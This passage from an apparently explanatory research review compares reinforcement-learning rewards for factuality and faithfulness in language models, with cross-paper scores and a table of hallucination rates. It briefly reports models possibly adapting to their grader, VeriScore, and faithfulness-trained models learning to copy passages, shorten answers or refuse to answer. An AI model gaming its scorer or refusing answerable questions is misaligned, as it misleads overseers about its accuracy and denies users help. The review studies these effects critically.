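The untrained Llama model's score varies by 15.5 points across papers, from 25.9% to 41.4%, while the largest reported improvement for that model is 21.2 points. Luo and colleagues ran VeriScore with GPT-5, whereas Chen and colleagues used smaller models trained for the task. Luo's team also gave the Llama models some preliminary training in reasoning, which their "untrained" figure may include. Scores from different papers therefore can't be compared directly, even when the metric has the same name. The change within each paper is more informative, and both independent teams found much smaller gains than the original paper did.

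In Luo and colleagues' run of Binary RAR, the policy may not have learned to be cautious. In the original experiment, the share of claims that were supported rose because the model made less than half as many claims. In Luo and colleagues' run, neither that share nor the measure of supported claims per answer changed much, so the total number of claims probably didn't either.

Their own method uses VeriScore to label each step of the model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer to rely on the reliable steps, and the model learns to imitate the rewritten answer. Across five question sets, Qwen3-8B's share of supported claims rose from 60.2% to 70.8%, though its answers became somewhat less detailed. VeriScore's labels were more useful for preparing examples than as a reward, the reverse of what Roit and colleagues found with their entailment classifier. However,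 VeriScore also graded the results, so the gain may partly come from the model adapting to VeriScore.

### How much carries over to supplied documents

Providing evidence had a far larger effect on biographies than either reward. When Luo and colleagues gave the untrained Qwen3-8B retrieved passages, its combined score for accuracy and detail rose from 39.9 to 84.4. A model that answers from memory can't report facts it never learned, so a factuality reward can mostly teach it to choose better among the facts it has or to say less. A faithfulness reward only has to teach a model to use the relevant facts already in the document it is given, so the weak results for factuality methods are not strong evidence against faithfulness rewards.

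The problems with scoring carry over more directly, because a scorer can reject supported claims or reward irrelevant ones whether the evidence comes from a user or a search engine. Pham and colleagues found that models trained to stay faithful to passages also learned to copy from them, shorten their answers or refuse to answer.

The effect of a reward is hard to isolate from commercial models' hallucination rates because developers usually change many parts of training at once. Chen and colleagues found that 44.7% of claims from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, were supported, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. They suspect that reinforcement learning on maths and coding neglected factuality, but the two models differ in other ways too. A clean test would need two versions of a model that differ only in the reward.

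### Who measured the outcome

The final table groups the main studies by who or what measured the errors. The measures differ, so the reductions aren't directly comparable. The first figure for *MedAgent-R1* is for a model trained with an answer-only reward. For the other studies, it is for the model before the method in question or after standard training.

The four human checks all involved supplied or retrieved evidence, and each found fewer errors. The factuality results in the table come from automatic scorers, and the two independent reruns found no improvement on biographies.

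| Measured by | Study | Errors counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward's own scorer | Yu and colleagues, HARPO | Hallucinated summaries | 7.3% | 1.1% |
| | Gui and colleagues, FaithRL | Unsupported reasoning steps | 48.6% | 17.5% |
| A scorer of similar design | Lin and colleagues, FLAME | Incorrect biography facts | 57.7% | 52.1% |
| | Huang and Chen, FactAlign | Unsupported claims | 22.6% | 20.4% |
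| | Chen and colleagues at Meta | Unsupported claims | 55.0% | 31.9% |
| A different scorer | Chen, Asai and colleagues, Binary RAR | Unsupported claims | 61.9% | 37.5% |
| | Si and colleagues, CANOE | Long answers not fully supported | 33.4% | 25.4% |
| Another team's scorer | Amatya and colleagues, FactGRPO | Unsupported biography claims | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| | Luo and colleagues, Binary RAR | Unsupported biography claims | 69.3% | 70.4% |
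| People | Roit and colleagues | Summaries not fully supported | 72.7% | 43.4% |
| | Kuthpadi Seethakantha and colleagues | Errors in clinical summaries | 29 | 15 |
| | Pham and colleagues, ASC | Unsupported authored sentences | 33.2% | 24.8% |
| | *MedAgent-R1* | Fabricated claims | 29.9% | 5.2% |
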